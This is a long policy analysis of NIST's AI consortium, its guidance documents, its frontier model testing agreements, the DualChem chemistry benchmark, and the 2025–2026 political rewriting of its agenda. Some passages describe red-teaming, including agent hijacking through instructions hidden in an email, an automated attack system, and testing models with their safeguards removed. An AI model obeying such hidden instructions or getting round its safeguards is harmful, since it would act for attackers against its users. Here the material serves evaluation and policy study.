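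The draft still does not say how much risk is too much. In the hospital example, a company would have to decide for itself whether 2 percentage points were acceptable, relying on figures much less certain than the ones above. NIST acknowledges that test results may not apply in real situations, that outsiders find it hard to imitate criminals, and that safeguards often fail when a user rewords a request.

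In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST said that after the first consultation it had added appendices on evaluation methods, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological misuse. It had also put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the advice for developers who publish their models' weights, and described what other companies in the supply chain could do.

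### Who deserves the credit

The documents can be compared by whom NIST credited, whether Biden's order required the work anyway, and whether NIST would probably have done it without the consortium.

| Document | Whom NIST credited | Did the order require it? | Likely without the consortium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | The 2023 public working group, public comments, and eight staff and guest researchers | Yes, by 26 July 2024 | Yes |
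| SP 800-218A | Feedback from people working on generative AI, and a virtual workshop (as reported by Tech Policy Press) | Yes, by 26 July 2024 | Yes |
| AI 100-4 | "The community", people who answered a request for information, and ten staff and guest researchers | Yes, as a report due by 26 June 2024 | Yes |
| AI 800-1 | More than 70 experts who commented on the first draft | Yes, by 26 July 2024 | Yes, perhaps with weaker appendices |

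The generative AI profile is the clearest case. In it, NIST thanked the public working group by name, which had been running for more than seven months when the consortium launched. NIST mentioned the consortium only in a standard paragraph about its AI work, as the AI Safety Institute's "companion". If the consortium's members had made a major contribution as a body, NIST could easily have thanked the consortium in the same sentence as the working group.

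The other credits are vaguer. "The community" could include consortium members, and some members did take part through the public route. NIST lists comments from two of them, Amazon on the draft profile and Adobe on the synthetic content draft. But nonmembers could comment in the same way, so these entries are not evidence that the consortium was needed. Outsiders also understood where the work came from. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a data protection nonprofit, described the synthetic content draft in its comments as a response to the White House.

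None of the five working groups had SP 800-218A in its mandate, but NIST released its draft and final versions on the same days as those of the generative AI profile. NIST was therefore able to produce a guide on this schedule without a working group. The comparison is imperfect because secure software is a more mature subject than the risks of generative AI, but it still makes it harder to argue that the first working group was essential to the profile.

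As further reasons to write the misuse guidelines, NIST cited the 2020 law on AI research, Biden's order, and an October 2024 national security memorandum that told the AI Safety Institute to publish guidance on testing powerful models. The 2020 law does not depend on who is president, so NIST could probably still finish the guidelines.

The second draft of these guidelines is also the publication most likely to have been influenced by the consortium. At the December 2024 plenary, members presented work on chemical and biological misuse and on safeguards. Six weeks later, NIST published the draft with a new 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on evaluation methods. The overlap suggests that the consortium had some influence, especially since the first chemical and biological task group may have been discussing these subjects for months. However, NIST had also asked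 the public for information on chemical and biological AI models that October, and it credited the improvements in general to the experts who sent comments. The draft was probably almost finished by the December meeting.

Other groups have claimed some of the credit. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that supports open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of the recommendations it sent in September 2024. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules, welcomed several changes in line with the group's earlier feedback. The two groups had quite different aims. Both had reasons to overstate their influence, but outsiders can compare their letters with the two drafts.

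That comparison would also be a fair way to look for the consortium's influence. A researcher could list every substantial change between the drafts and cross out those that match a public comment. Some of the remaining changes would come from NIST's own staff, so this would not give an exact figure, but it might still show whether the consortium could have contributed much.

NIST sometimes specifies how it produced a document. It says AI 800-4, a later report on monitoring AI systems after release, came from practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review. It has also begun to name the consortium in its plans. Its 2026 road map for responding to AI incidents proposes using a consortium task group to discuss highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

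All four documents would therefore very likely exist without the consortium. It is less clear whether they would have been as good, because members' advice could have prevented mistakes in ways the text doesn't show.

### Who uses the documents

The best evidence of uptake of NIST's generative AI profile is a Texas law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, prohibits people from developing or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. One of its defenses lets a company that finds a violation through internal review avoid liability if it substantially complies with the profile or another recognized framework. The legislature named the profile by its full title, so a voluntary document now has some legal value for companies doing business in Texas.

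The Texas defense refers to the most recent version of the profile. If NIST removed harmful bias from the list of risks, a company could rely on the shorter version in a Texas court without the legislature voting on the change. NIST therefore influences the law more than its lack of regulatory powers suggests. But a company can use another framework, and following NIST's advice would not by itself excuse a violation that somebody else discovered.

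Most other legal references are to the parent documents. Colorado's AI law, as signed in May 2024, pointed companies to the AI RMF. Legislators could not have cited the finished profile, which NIST published two months later. In 2024, federal agencies began collecting forms in which software suppliers declared that they followed certain secure development practices. Those practices came from the original framework, without the AI additions in SP 800-218A. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, but not to follow any of the four NIST documents.

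It is harder to tell whether AI developers have changed their practices. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy linking tests for dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and OpenAI published a similar one that December, both before NIST's first draft on misuse. If either company now writes threat profiles and tests its models before release, that is consistent with the guidelines but does not show that the company is following them. NIST may have learned these practices from the companies. In the second draft, it encourages developers to align their transparency reports with their existing public commitments, including those that companies made to the White House.

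No published study seems to have measured whether developers follow any of the four documents, partly because most of the recommended work happens inside companies. Outsiders normally cannot see a company's threat profiles, its instructions to red teams, or the risk estimates behind its decisions to release models. Only a few of the 20 practices on misuse leave public evidence, such as transparency reports, rewards for people who find flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith.

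A study could start with those policies, checking which developers had each one before July 2024, which adopted one later, and whether the wording resembles NIST's. It could also compare when consortium members and other companies adopted them. If members did so sooner, the consortium might have helped, although companies that volunteer for a safety consortium may have been more careful to begin with.

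## Frontier model testing outside the consortium

Government evaluators can examine some AI models that outsiders cannot, including unreleased ones, under testing agreements with individual developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have signed such agreements. All five have also belonged to the consortium, Google DeepMind through its parent company, so membership evidently was not enough for this kind of testing.

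### Why members did not do this testing together

NIST said from the start that it would not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, which ruled out some frontier model testing. The consortium's agreement also keeps results about particular models out of its publications if the results may raise national security concerns. That clause limits only what the public sees, so if a working group had tested a model's knowledge of nerve agents, its members would still have had the questions, answers and score.

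Material used to test models for dangerous capabilities is itself dangerous. To check whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, testers need an expert's account of the correct method, and each correct answer from the model is another such account. Tests of hacking have the same problem. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that detailed benchmarks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems.

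The risk of a leak also grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each organization that receives a dangerous answer has a 1 percent chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2 percent with two organizations and about 87 percent with 200. NIST could share the answer with only a few trusted members, but that would be close to having a separate agreement with each of them.

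Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid testing in a large group. Rivals could learn how capable an unreleased model is from its scores, and how to get past its safeguards from the testers' accounts. Classified work legally requires security clearances, which most members' staff presumably don't have, and some members are foreign organizations.

### How a bilateral agreement works

The AI Safety Institute, as the NIST unit was then called, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The institute would get access to each company's major new models before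 and after release. It would also work with the company on ways to evaluate capabilities and risks and to reduce those risks (ANSI, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*, 2024).

The memoranda gave NIST little legal power over either company, but they created a clear expectation that each would provide a model. A consortium member, by contrast, can pay its fee for five years without offering one.

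Developers frequently give evaluators versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about making pathogens and answers 5 of the others correctly, but would get 60 right without its safeguards. Evaluators need both scores because the 5 indicates how much an ordinary user could learn from the model, and the 60 indicates how much someone could learn by getting around the safeguards or stealing the weights.

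The evaluators then need people who can judge the answers. NIST is not a weapons laboratory, so in November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government. As listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it began with:

- the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency
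- ten national laboratories and the Department of Energy, which oversees them
- Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

These agencies agreed to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. The subjects of this work include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part. Like the consortium, the taskforce pools expertise that NIST lacks, but its members are all government bodies, which can more easily handle secrets.

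The current agreements also support testing in classified environments. This could let evaluators compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, which they could not safely enter into a company's public chatbot. Evaluators from different agencies give feedback through the taskforce. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements, so developers seem free to decide whether to fix a problem or delay a release. The unit can also retest a model after its release.

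NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk reported that NIST had by then renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not list the terms it had changed.

### More than 40 evaluations

By the May 2026 announcement, the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST does not seem to have announced a newer total. If all of the evaluations followed the first agreements, the unit completed about two a month. NIST did not define an evaluation, so testing one model for both hacking and biology might count once or twice. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many models the unit examined.

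NIST's figure also counts completed evaluations, not published ones. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) put the number published at more than 40, which is probably a misreading of that figure. The unit did publish some results. In November 2024, for example, the institute and its British counterpart released a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

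Even this limited publication may have stopped. According to The Standing, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the unit to stop publishing until the government had implemented an executive order on AI security that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, also reported the halt and said that testing would continue, with results going to internal government channels. Both accounts are secondhand, so the details are uncertain.

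The news site Semafor reported that officials had met the June order's 1 August deadline for a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, and only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Next Web reported that the government would get a 30-day preview of models before release and had classified the benchmarks and thresholds.

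Evaluators have thirty days, while an attacker could spend months. The models with reduced safeguards are therefore important because they let evaluators use that time to measure what a model can do instead of looking for ways around its refusals.

Classifying the benchmarks is easy to defend, but keeping the whole process secret is harder to justify. Campus Technology noted that this secrecy prevents customers, smaller developers and researchers from judging whether the government applies its rules consistently. A company that officials have not briefed also has to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what that would involve.

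A columnist at Semafor acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, but argued that the government did not yet have much to hide, since the field was as young as aviation in the 1920s. That argument is only partly convincing, because the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations and so must have had some methods. If those methods are immature, outside researchers could help find their faults. The government could at least publish which models it tested, for how long and with what kind of access, without releasing the test questions.

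### Scale AI and DualChem

NIST has also developed tests with one outside partner at a time. In February 2025 the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing systems for AI models. The partnership operates under a CRADA, the same type of contract that consortium members sign.

Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* described a plan for the company and the institute to design evaluations together. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. The government would not have to build its own testing infrastructure. Scale suggested that the evaluations could cover math, reasoning and coding.

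The partners' first benchmark, DualChem, came out about 20 months later. A Scale executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that Scale had asked which national security area to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing substances. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

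Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, such as asking for a bomb recipe. DualChem instead has realistic dual-use questions, whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of asking how to synthesize a protein, since the same process could make a useful or a harmful material.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models and reported that they generally answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67 percent. With 600 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 17-point gap. The gap's implications for safety are less clear. Sehwag said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. To measure that directly, researchers would have to compare how novices do on the same task with and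 without the model. A model could answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and still be of little use to a beginner who cannot carry out the procedure.

Models often rated a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway. This can be reasonable, since a model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to chemists. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. The models' severity ratings also differed significantly from the experts'. A developer therefore cannot assume that training a model to recognize risky questions will also teach it when to refuse.

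Scale kept the questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them, but secrecy is hard to maintain when the models run on the developers' own servers. Another NIST partnership might help. Edwards reported that in March 2026 NIST began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

Scale also has an interest in the results. It hopes to build more benchmarks for the government, and Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a 49 percent stake in the company in June 2025. Independent researchers would need some access to the questions to check Scale's figures.

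### How the approaches compare

| | Consortium | Bilateral testing agreements | Scale partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | NIST and about 187 listed institutions | The NIST unit and one developer, with help from other agencies | The NIST unit and one company |
| Secrecy | Members wait for NIST to publish joint results | Some tests classified; reportedly no public results since June 2026 | Questions secret, overall scores public |
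| Speed | Depends on many volunteers and on NIST | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | One benchmark in about 20 months |
| Published results | No major guidelines in its own name in 2024–2025 | A few reports | DualChem's main findings |
| What a developer provides | A small fee and staff time | A model before release, often with reduced safeguards | Access to a model, possibly the public version |

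The bilateral agreements are clearly better for finding out what a particular unreleased model can do. But a developer that dislikes the process can probably withdraw, and the public has to trust that the government asked sensible questions. The Scale partnership gave the public more information per test than most of the bilateral evaluations, partly because Scale had a commercial reason to publicize its work. But it was slow, and AI companies released several generations of models during those 20 months.

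The consortium looks weak in this comparison partly because NIST designed it to develop methods rather than test particular models. A fairer question is whether its work could help the evaluators.

### What the consortium could still add

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), external evaluators have no uniform rules, hold much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest.

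The consortium could write a standard disclosure form for these assessments. An evaluator would state who paid for the work, which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, how much time it had, and whether the developer could edit the report. None of this information would help an attacker. The consortium's launch list included both developers and evaluators such as METR. The developers might resist a rule on editing, but a public disagreement about it would be informative.

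Members could also measure how much results vary between laboratories. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR it was "very difficult" to learn much from evaluations beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a full system and then several systems working together.

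Suppose five members run the same harmless 600-question chemistry test on the same public model and report scores of 40, 44, 52, 55 and 59 percent. The average is 50 percent, and the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 2 points, so most of the variation must come from how the laboratories ran the test. Government evaluators could then be more cautious about their own secret scores on similar tests without revealing them to consortium members.

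## How a change of administration rewrote the consortium

Whether the consortium ever takes on that kind of work depends heavily on who is president. Congress has not passed a law specifically for it. Biden set its first agenda by executive order, which a new president can revoke, and NIST wrote the consortium's rules into contracts that it can amend for every member at once. The Trump administration used both powers. NIST kept the consortium and much of its technical purpose but removed safety, fairness and responsibility from the consortium's stated goals.

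### An order to revoke and contracts to amend

Biden's order had supplied most of the working groups' instructions, though it was not the consortium's legal basis. When Trump revoked the order, NIST kept its agreements with nearly 300 organizations but lost the instructions it had built their work around.

Officials at NIST and the Department of Commerce changed the consortium's direction by writing new priorities into an amendment and sending it to the members, who could sign or lose their membership. They did not need a vote in Congress. Agencies generally have to ask for public comment before changing a binding regulation, but the consortium is not a regulation, so NIST could announce the new scope in a notice.

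Biden's officials had benefited from the same freedom. NIST was able to publish the consortium's founding notice three days after he signed his executive order on AI because it didn't need a law or a formal rule first.

### Two bills that lapsed

In 2024 members of both parties tried to put the arrangement into law. In April Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a legal basis and a supporting consortium. The Senate commerce committee approved it on 31 July. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a center at NIST with a similar consortium. The House science committee approved it in September. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025,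 17 days before Trump took office.

Obernolte left the word "safety" out of his bill's title nine months before it disappeared from the institute's name, so some of the discomfort with the word predates the new administration.

Neither bill would likely have protected the consortium's agenda. Congress ordered NIST to write the AI RMF, and the White House still told the agency to remove several topics from it. A law would probably have made the consortium harder to close or neglect, especially if Congress had asked for regular reports. To protect the agenda as well, Congress would have had to list the subjects in detail, but such a list would have made the bills harder to pass and might have become outdated.

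### The first weeks of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to revoke it, as The National (2026) noted when NIST renamed the consortium. The platform had also called for AI development rooted in "human flourishing", a phrase that soon appeared in the members' contracts.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order did not mention the consortium, but the review clearly covered it, since NIST had described the project in 2023 as "in service of" Biden's priorities.

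The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February that she would step down, and none of its staff went to that month's AI summit in Paris, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Vice President JD Vance attended the summit, where he called for international rules that foster AI technology rather than strangle it and argued that AI should be free from "ideological bias".

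On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST, about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

That prediction was wrong, since the renamed unit completed dozens of evaluations over the next year. But the reports described a plan, so they are weak evidence of how many people NIST actually lost, or how many of those had worked with the consortium. NIST was still worried about staffing a year later. In slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) asked how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

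Money was tight even before the change of administration. In March 2024 Congress had allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute, and the consortium's fees could add very little. The volunteer consortium depended on a few NIST employees to call meetings, merge drafts and answer emails. It could stall if they left, even if nobody decided to close it.

### The amended agreement of March 2025

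In early March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement. It has not published the amended text, so the main evidence is a Wired report, reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. According to that report, NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also deleted from the agreement the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labeling synthetic content.

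NIST asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The second half comes almost word for word from Trump's Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In 2024, NIST had likewise copied most of the working groups' instructions from Biden's order. But when it turned Trump's priorities into a work program for the consortium, the member organizations had already joined on other terms.

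NIST had previously encouraged members to help find and fix discrimination by AI models on grounds such as race, sex, age or wealth. One researcher at a partner organization told Wired anonymously that they feared discriminatory algorithms would now go unchecked and harm ordinary users.

The two aims overlap technically. To look for racial discrimination, a tester could give a model 500 pairs of rental applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and count the pairs in which it recommends only one applicant. To look for political bias, the tester could use 500 pairs of requests for a speech that are identical except for the politician's party, and count the pairs in which the model writes only one speech. The software, sampling and error estimates would be the same. Members who had built the first test could therefore switch to the second with little extra work, but the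 models landlords use to screen applicants would then go untested for racial discrimination.

Paired questions work less well for detecting bias other than unequal treatment of two parties. Testers would struggle to agree on the neutral answer to a question about immigration policy, for example, and NIST does not seem to have proposed one. The administration has also told the agency to compare Chinese models' answers with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, which is easier because testers can refer to published statements.

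### A long silence

After the December 2024 plenary, NIST published almost nothing about the consortium for nearly 18 months. Its public pages also fell behind its contracts, so an organization relying on them would have had an outdated idea of what it was applying to join. The consortium's old FAQ, last updated on 5 June 2025, still gave its subject as "trustworthy and responsible AI". By then members had received an agreement without some of that language, and Lutnick had removed "safety" from the institute's name two days earlier.

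The White House drew attention to the consortium again on 23 July 2025, when it published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 recommended policies, over 25 of which named NIST. One recommended that the agency convene the "NIST AI Consortium", a name NIST itself adopted ten months later. The plan repeated the 2023 goal of a new measurement science, but the methods were now meant to promote "the development of AI", and the words "safe and trustworthy" were gone.

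NIST took three days to act on Biden's order but ten months to act on this recommendation. The recommendation had no deadline and competed with two dozen others, which may explain the delay. NIST's website dates the application page for new members to 19 December 2025, so staff were probably preparing to reopen the consortium by then. The March 2026 slides still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium as upcoming.

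NIST still consulted widely during this time, but mostly through channels that anyone could use without signing a research agreement. It received about 400 submissions when it asked the public how to secure AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. More than 1,700 people registered for one of its webinars on AI standards. It also published a report on statistical models for evaluations and a draft guide to automated testing.

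The slides give one hint of what the consortium was doing for the government's evaluators. NIST listed the consortium's members, which then numbered "290+ organizations", alongside a few individual partners, including METR, RAND and SecureBio. Agreements with this combined group gave the evaluators access to private benchmarks and to proprietary data for tracking how AI spreads through the economy. NIST did not separate the members' contributions from the individual partners', but the partners seem much more likely to have supplied the benchmarks.

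### The notice of May 2026

NIST announced the new name and scope in the Federal Register on 29 May 2026 (91 FR 32007). FedScoop described it as the first news of the consortium "in some time". NIST cited the 2020 law on AI research, Executive Order 14179 and the Action Plan as grounds for the change. In the accompanying release, NIST also cited its own strategy for American technology leadership, and described the consortium's aims as building an AI evaluation ecosystem, investing in science that uses AI, and promoting AI made in the United States.

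The deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, largely reused wording from NIST's 2023 founding notice to explain the consortium's new purpose. The notice gave four reasons for expanding NIST's AI measurement work: to manage the broad risks of AI, protect "the public and our planet", reduce uncertainty in the market, and encourage "even more extraordinary AI technological innovations". Burkhardt repeated only the last reason. He kept the part about using the wider community's "interests and capabilities" almost word for word.

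NIST has revised the official purpose in the same way, leaving the first half alone and changing what the methods should promote.

| Date | Where NIST or the White House used it | What the consortium's methods should promote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding notice | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "the development of AI" |
| May 2026 | Second notice | "the development and use of AI" |
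| July 2026 | Approved statement for members | "innovative and secure development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | Application page | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

NIST also wrote in 2023 that the consortium's work "will be open and transparent and provide a hub for interested parties". The current application page still describes a hub but no longer promises openness. The new wording is more accurate, since NIST offers the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes only to members.

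The list of possible subjects grew. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the notice, lists 13, including healthcare, energy, agriculture, law enforcement, secure data centers and the monitoring of AI systems after release. Authenticating digital content is also listed, although NIST had reportedly removed it from members' agreements a year earlier. Any national security research would take place in separate groups. NIST would choose these groups at its sole discretion, and they would have to meet extra security requirements, so other members could know little about the consortium's most sensitive work.

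NIST was a little inconsistent about whether current members had to sign amendments reflecting the new direction. NIST (2026) wrote in the notice that they "may be asked" to sign, but told them in a release the same day that they must. In its later guidance to members, NIST assumes that signing is required.

### The order on "super intelligence"

Four months later, on 29 September 2026, Trump changed the consortium's vocabulary again. His order, published in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law allows. He argued that the old name no longer does justice to current systems, which do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* instead said that the president wanted to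 improve AI's public image, and cited a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

The order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so for now NIST is measuring the same systems as before. But Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should expand on or replace the old one. A narrower definition covering only the most capable models would affect the consortium much more than the new name, because many of its members work with ordinary AI systems.

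Existing contracts do not have to change under the order, so members did not need another amendment, but NIST rewrote the application page in the new vocabulary. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people at almost everything, and nobody has an established way to measure such a system. A foreign laboratory could easily misunderstand a request for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology". The standards committees that receive NIST's drafts are outside the executive branch and can keep writing "artificial intelligence", so someone will have to translate between the two terms.

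### The expertise that NIST asks for

In its 2023 notice, NIST asked consortium members to have expertise in at least one of 17 areas. In October 2026, the consortium's application page listed 11.

| Area in the 2023 notice | On the October 2026 page |
|---|---|
| Data and data documentation | Kept |
| AI metrology | Kept, with "Super Intelligence" for "AI" |
| AI governance | Kept, with "Super Intelligence" for "AI" |
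| AI safety | Removed |
| Trustworthy AI | Removed |
| Responsible AI | Removed |
| AI system design and development | Kept, with "Super Intelligence" for "AI" |
| AI system deployment | Kept, with "Super Intelligence" for "AI" |
| AI red-teaming | Removed |
| Human-AI teaming and interaction | Removed |
| Test, evaluation, validation and verification methods | Kept |
| Socio-technical methods | Removed |
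| AI fairness | Removed |
| AI explainability and interpretability | Kept, with "Super Intelligence" for "AI" |
| Workforce skills | Kept |
| Psychometrics | Kept |
| Economic analysis | Kept |
| (not on the list) | Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities |

NIST kept ten areas, five unchanged and five with the new name for AI. It removed seven and added one. Those it kept are mostly technical skills, or fields such as economics that can serve any agenda. It removed safety, trustworthiness, responsibility and fairness, which are all goals. Socio-technical methods, which study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, are harder to classify, as is research on how people work with AI. Critics of the industry have often relied on both.

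The new area covers part of what NIST removed. If someone can trick a hospital's chatbot into revealing patients' records, the chatbot has a security vulnerability. If the hospital's scheduling software gives women later appointments than men with the same symptoms, no attacker is involved, and a security expert would have no particular reason to notice. The 2023 list covered both problems, but the current list covers the second only if somebody raises it under a general heading such as testing or governance.

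NIST also changed what it wants members to contribute besides expertise. In 2023 it wanted models, data and products that would show ways of making AI safe and trustworthy "through the AI risk management framework". Now it wants ones that help enable the development of super intelligence systems, and it no longer mentions the framework in this request.

### How much of the work changed

Some of the removed subjects continue at NIST under other headings, most clearly red-teaming. By March 2026 the unit that evaluates advanced models had built an automated red-teaming system, which keeps varying its attacks on an AI agent and retains the ones that work best. The system measures how much effort it takes to exploit a model. NIST has used it to study agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead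 of its user. The unit's agreements with developers also waive the developers' terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. NIST may no longer think it needs the consortium for red-teaming.

NIST's work on synthetic content has shifted toward forensic use. In 2024 it mainly concerned how the public could tell real images from generated ones. The Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. NIST planned a working group of forensic specialists, consulted Secret Service examiners, and aimed to release a first kit of data and tools in September 2026. Such a benchmark could help a court decide whether a recording is genuine, but it would do little for a voter who sees a fake video online.

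Even the word "trustworthy" has survived in places. In the March 2026 slides, NIST's information technology laboratory still listed its first aim as transforming the measurement of "AI system trustworthiness". It also still runs ARIA, a program on the risks and impacts of AI that one of the consortium's new task groups will support. NIST staff seem to have kept much of their earlier research and removed the words most likely to attract attention from political appointees, although nobody at the agency has said so publicly.

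Fairness is the topic most likely to have actually been lost, because none of the six new task groups focuses mainly on discrimination against people. The group with "bias" in its name works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts.

The list of skills also affects the work by influencing who applies. In 2023 a fair housing organization could see "AI Fairness" on the list and know that NIST wanted its expertise. Today it would have to present itself as an expert in governance or testing and hope that NIST agreed. If enough groups don't apply, nobody in the meeting will ask for a test on rental applications, even if the testing method is neutral.

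### Reasons and objections

In answers to members' questions, NIST presented the changes as an expansion, writing that much of the earlier work would continue and that it wanted to broaden the consortium's focus on measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". The administration argues more broadly that Biden's officials burdened AI developers and built political opinions into technical guidance. When Lutnick renamed the institute, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

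The complaint about regulation is weak when applied to the consortium. Members never had to follow its guidance, so removing "safety" from the agreement did not free any company from a duty. A stronger argument is that companies have reason to care what goes into voluntary documents, as the Texas law shows. There is also a reasonable case for working on adoption. A hospital that cannot tell whether an AI system is accurate may refuse to buy a good one, so better tests would help both the hospital and its patients.

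Critics mostly object to what NIST removed. Several civil rights and consumer groups joined the consortium when its stated purpose was safe and trustworthy AI. How quickly the agenda can change also matters to companies. A developer that assigned two engineers to a project on labeling synthetic content in 2024 may have seen the subject disappear from its agreement in 2025 and return to the consortium's list in 2026. That developer would be sensible to commit less next time, whichever party is in power.

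### What members can say now

NIST has also tightened its publicity rules. Many members wrote their own statements in 2024, but the amended agreement limits them to one approved text. In July 2026, NIST told members that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it would take "appropriate action" if it found any. NIST did not specify the action, but it can end a membership.

Members had asked NIST whether they could write on LinkedIn that they belonged to the consortium or were excited to join it. The rule lets them post only the approved text and share NIST's own announcements. They can't share a newspaper article about the consortium, because the original source has to be NIST. A member that wants to publish an opinion piece elsewhere has to send the draft to the consortium's staff, who work with NIST's public affairs office "to review and clear the request".

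NIST did not limit this last requirement to articles about the consortium, but presumably meant to. If so, a university could still publish a critical article on federal AI policy without asking, but it would need clearance to write that its task group had ignored a problem. The public would benefit most from members' views on the consortium's own work.

The fixed text keeps members from implying that NIST approves of their products, but NIST could have required only a disclaimer and let members write the rest. The rule also stops members from complaining, so readers can no longer infer much from a member's silence about the new agenda.

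### Who signed and who left

NIST sent draft amendments to all original members whose agreements were still active. Correcting errors in names and staff lists took time, and at the end of July 2026 the agency was still telling members to wait until this round of amendments was finished before adding anyone to their teams. It has not published how many members signed, refused or left.

The membership list had 187 institutions in October 2026. If these are the ones that signed, about two-thirds of the earlier members did so, or somewhat fewer if some of the 187 are new. If the list also includes members that have not yet replied, the share that signed is even smaller.

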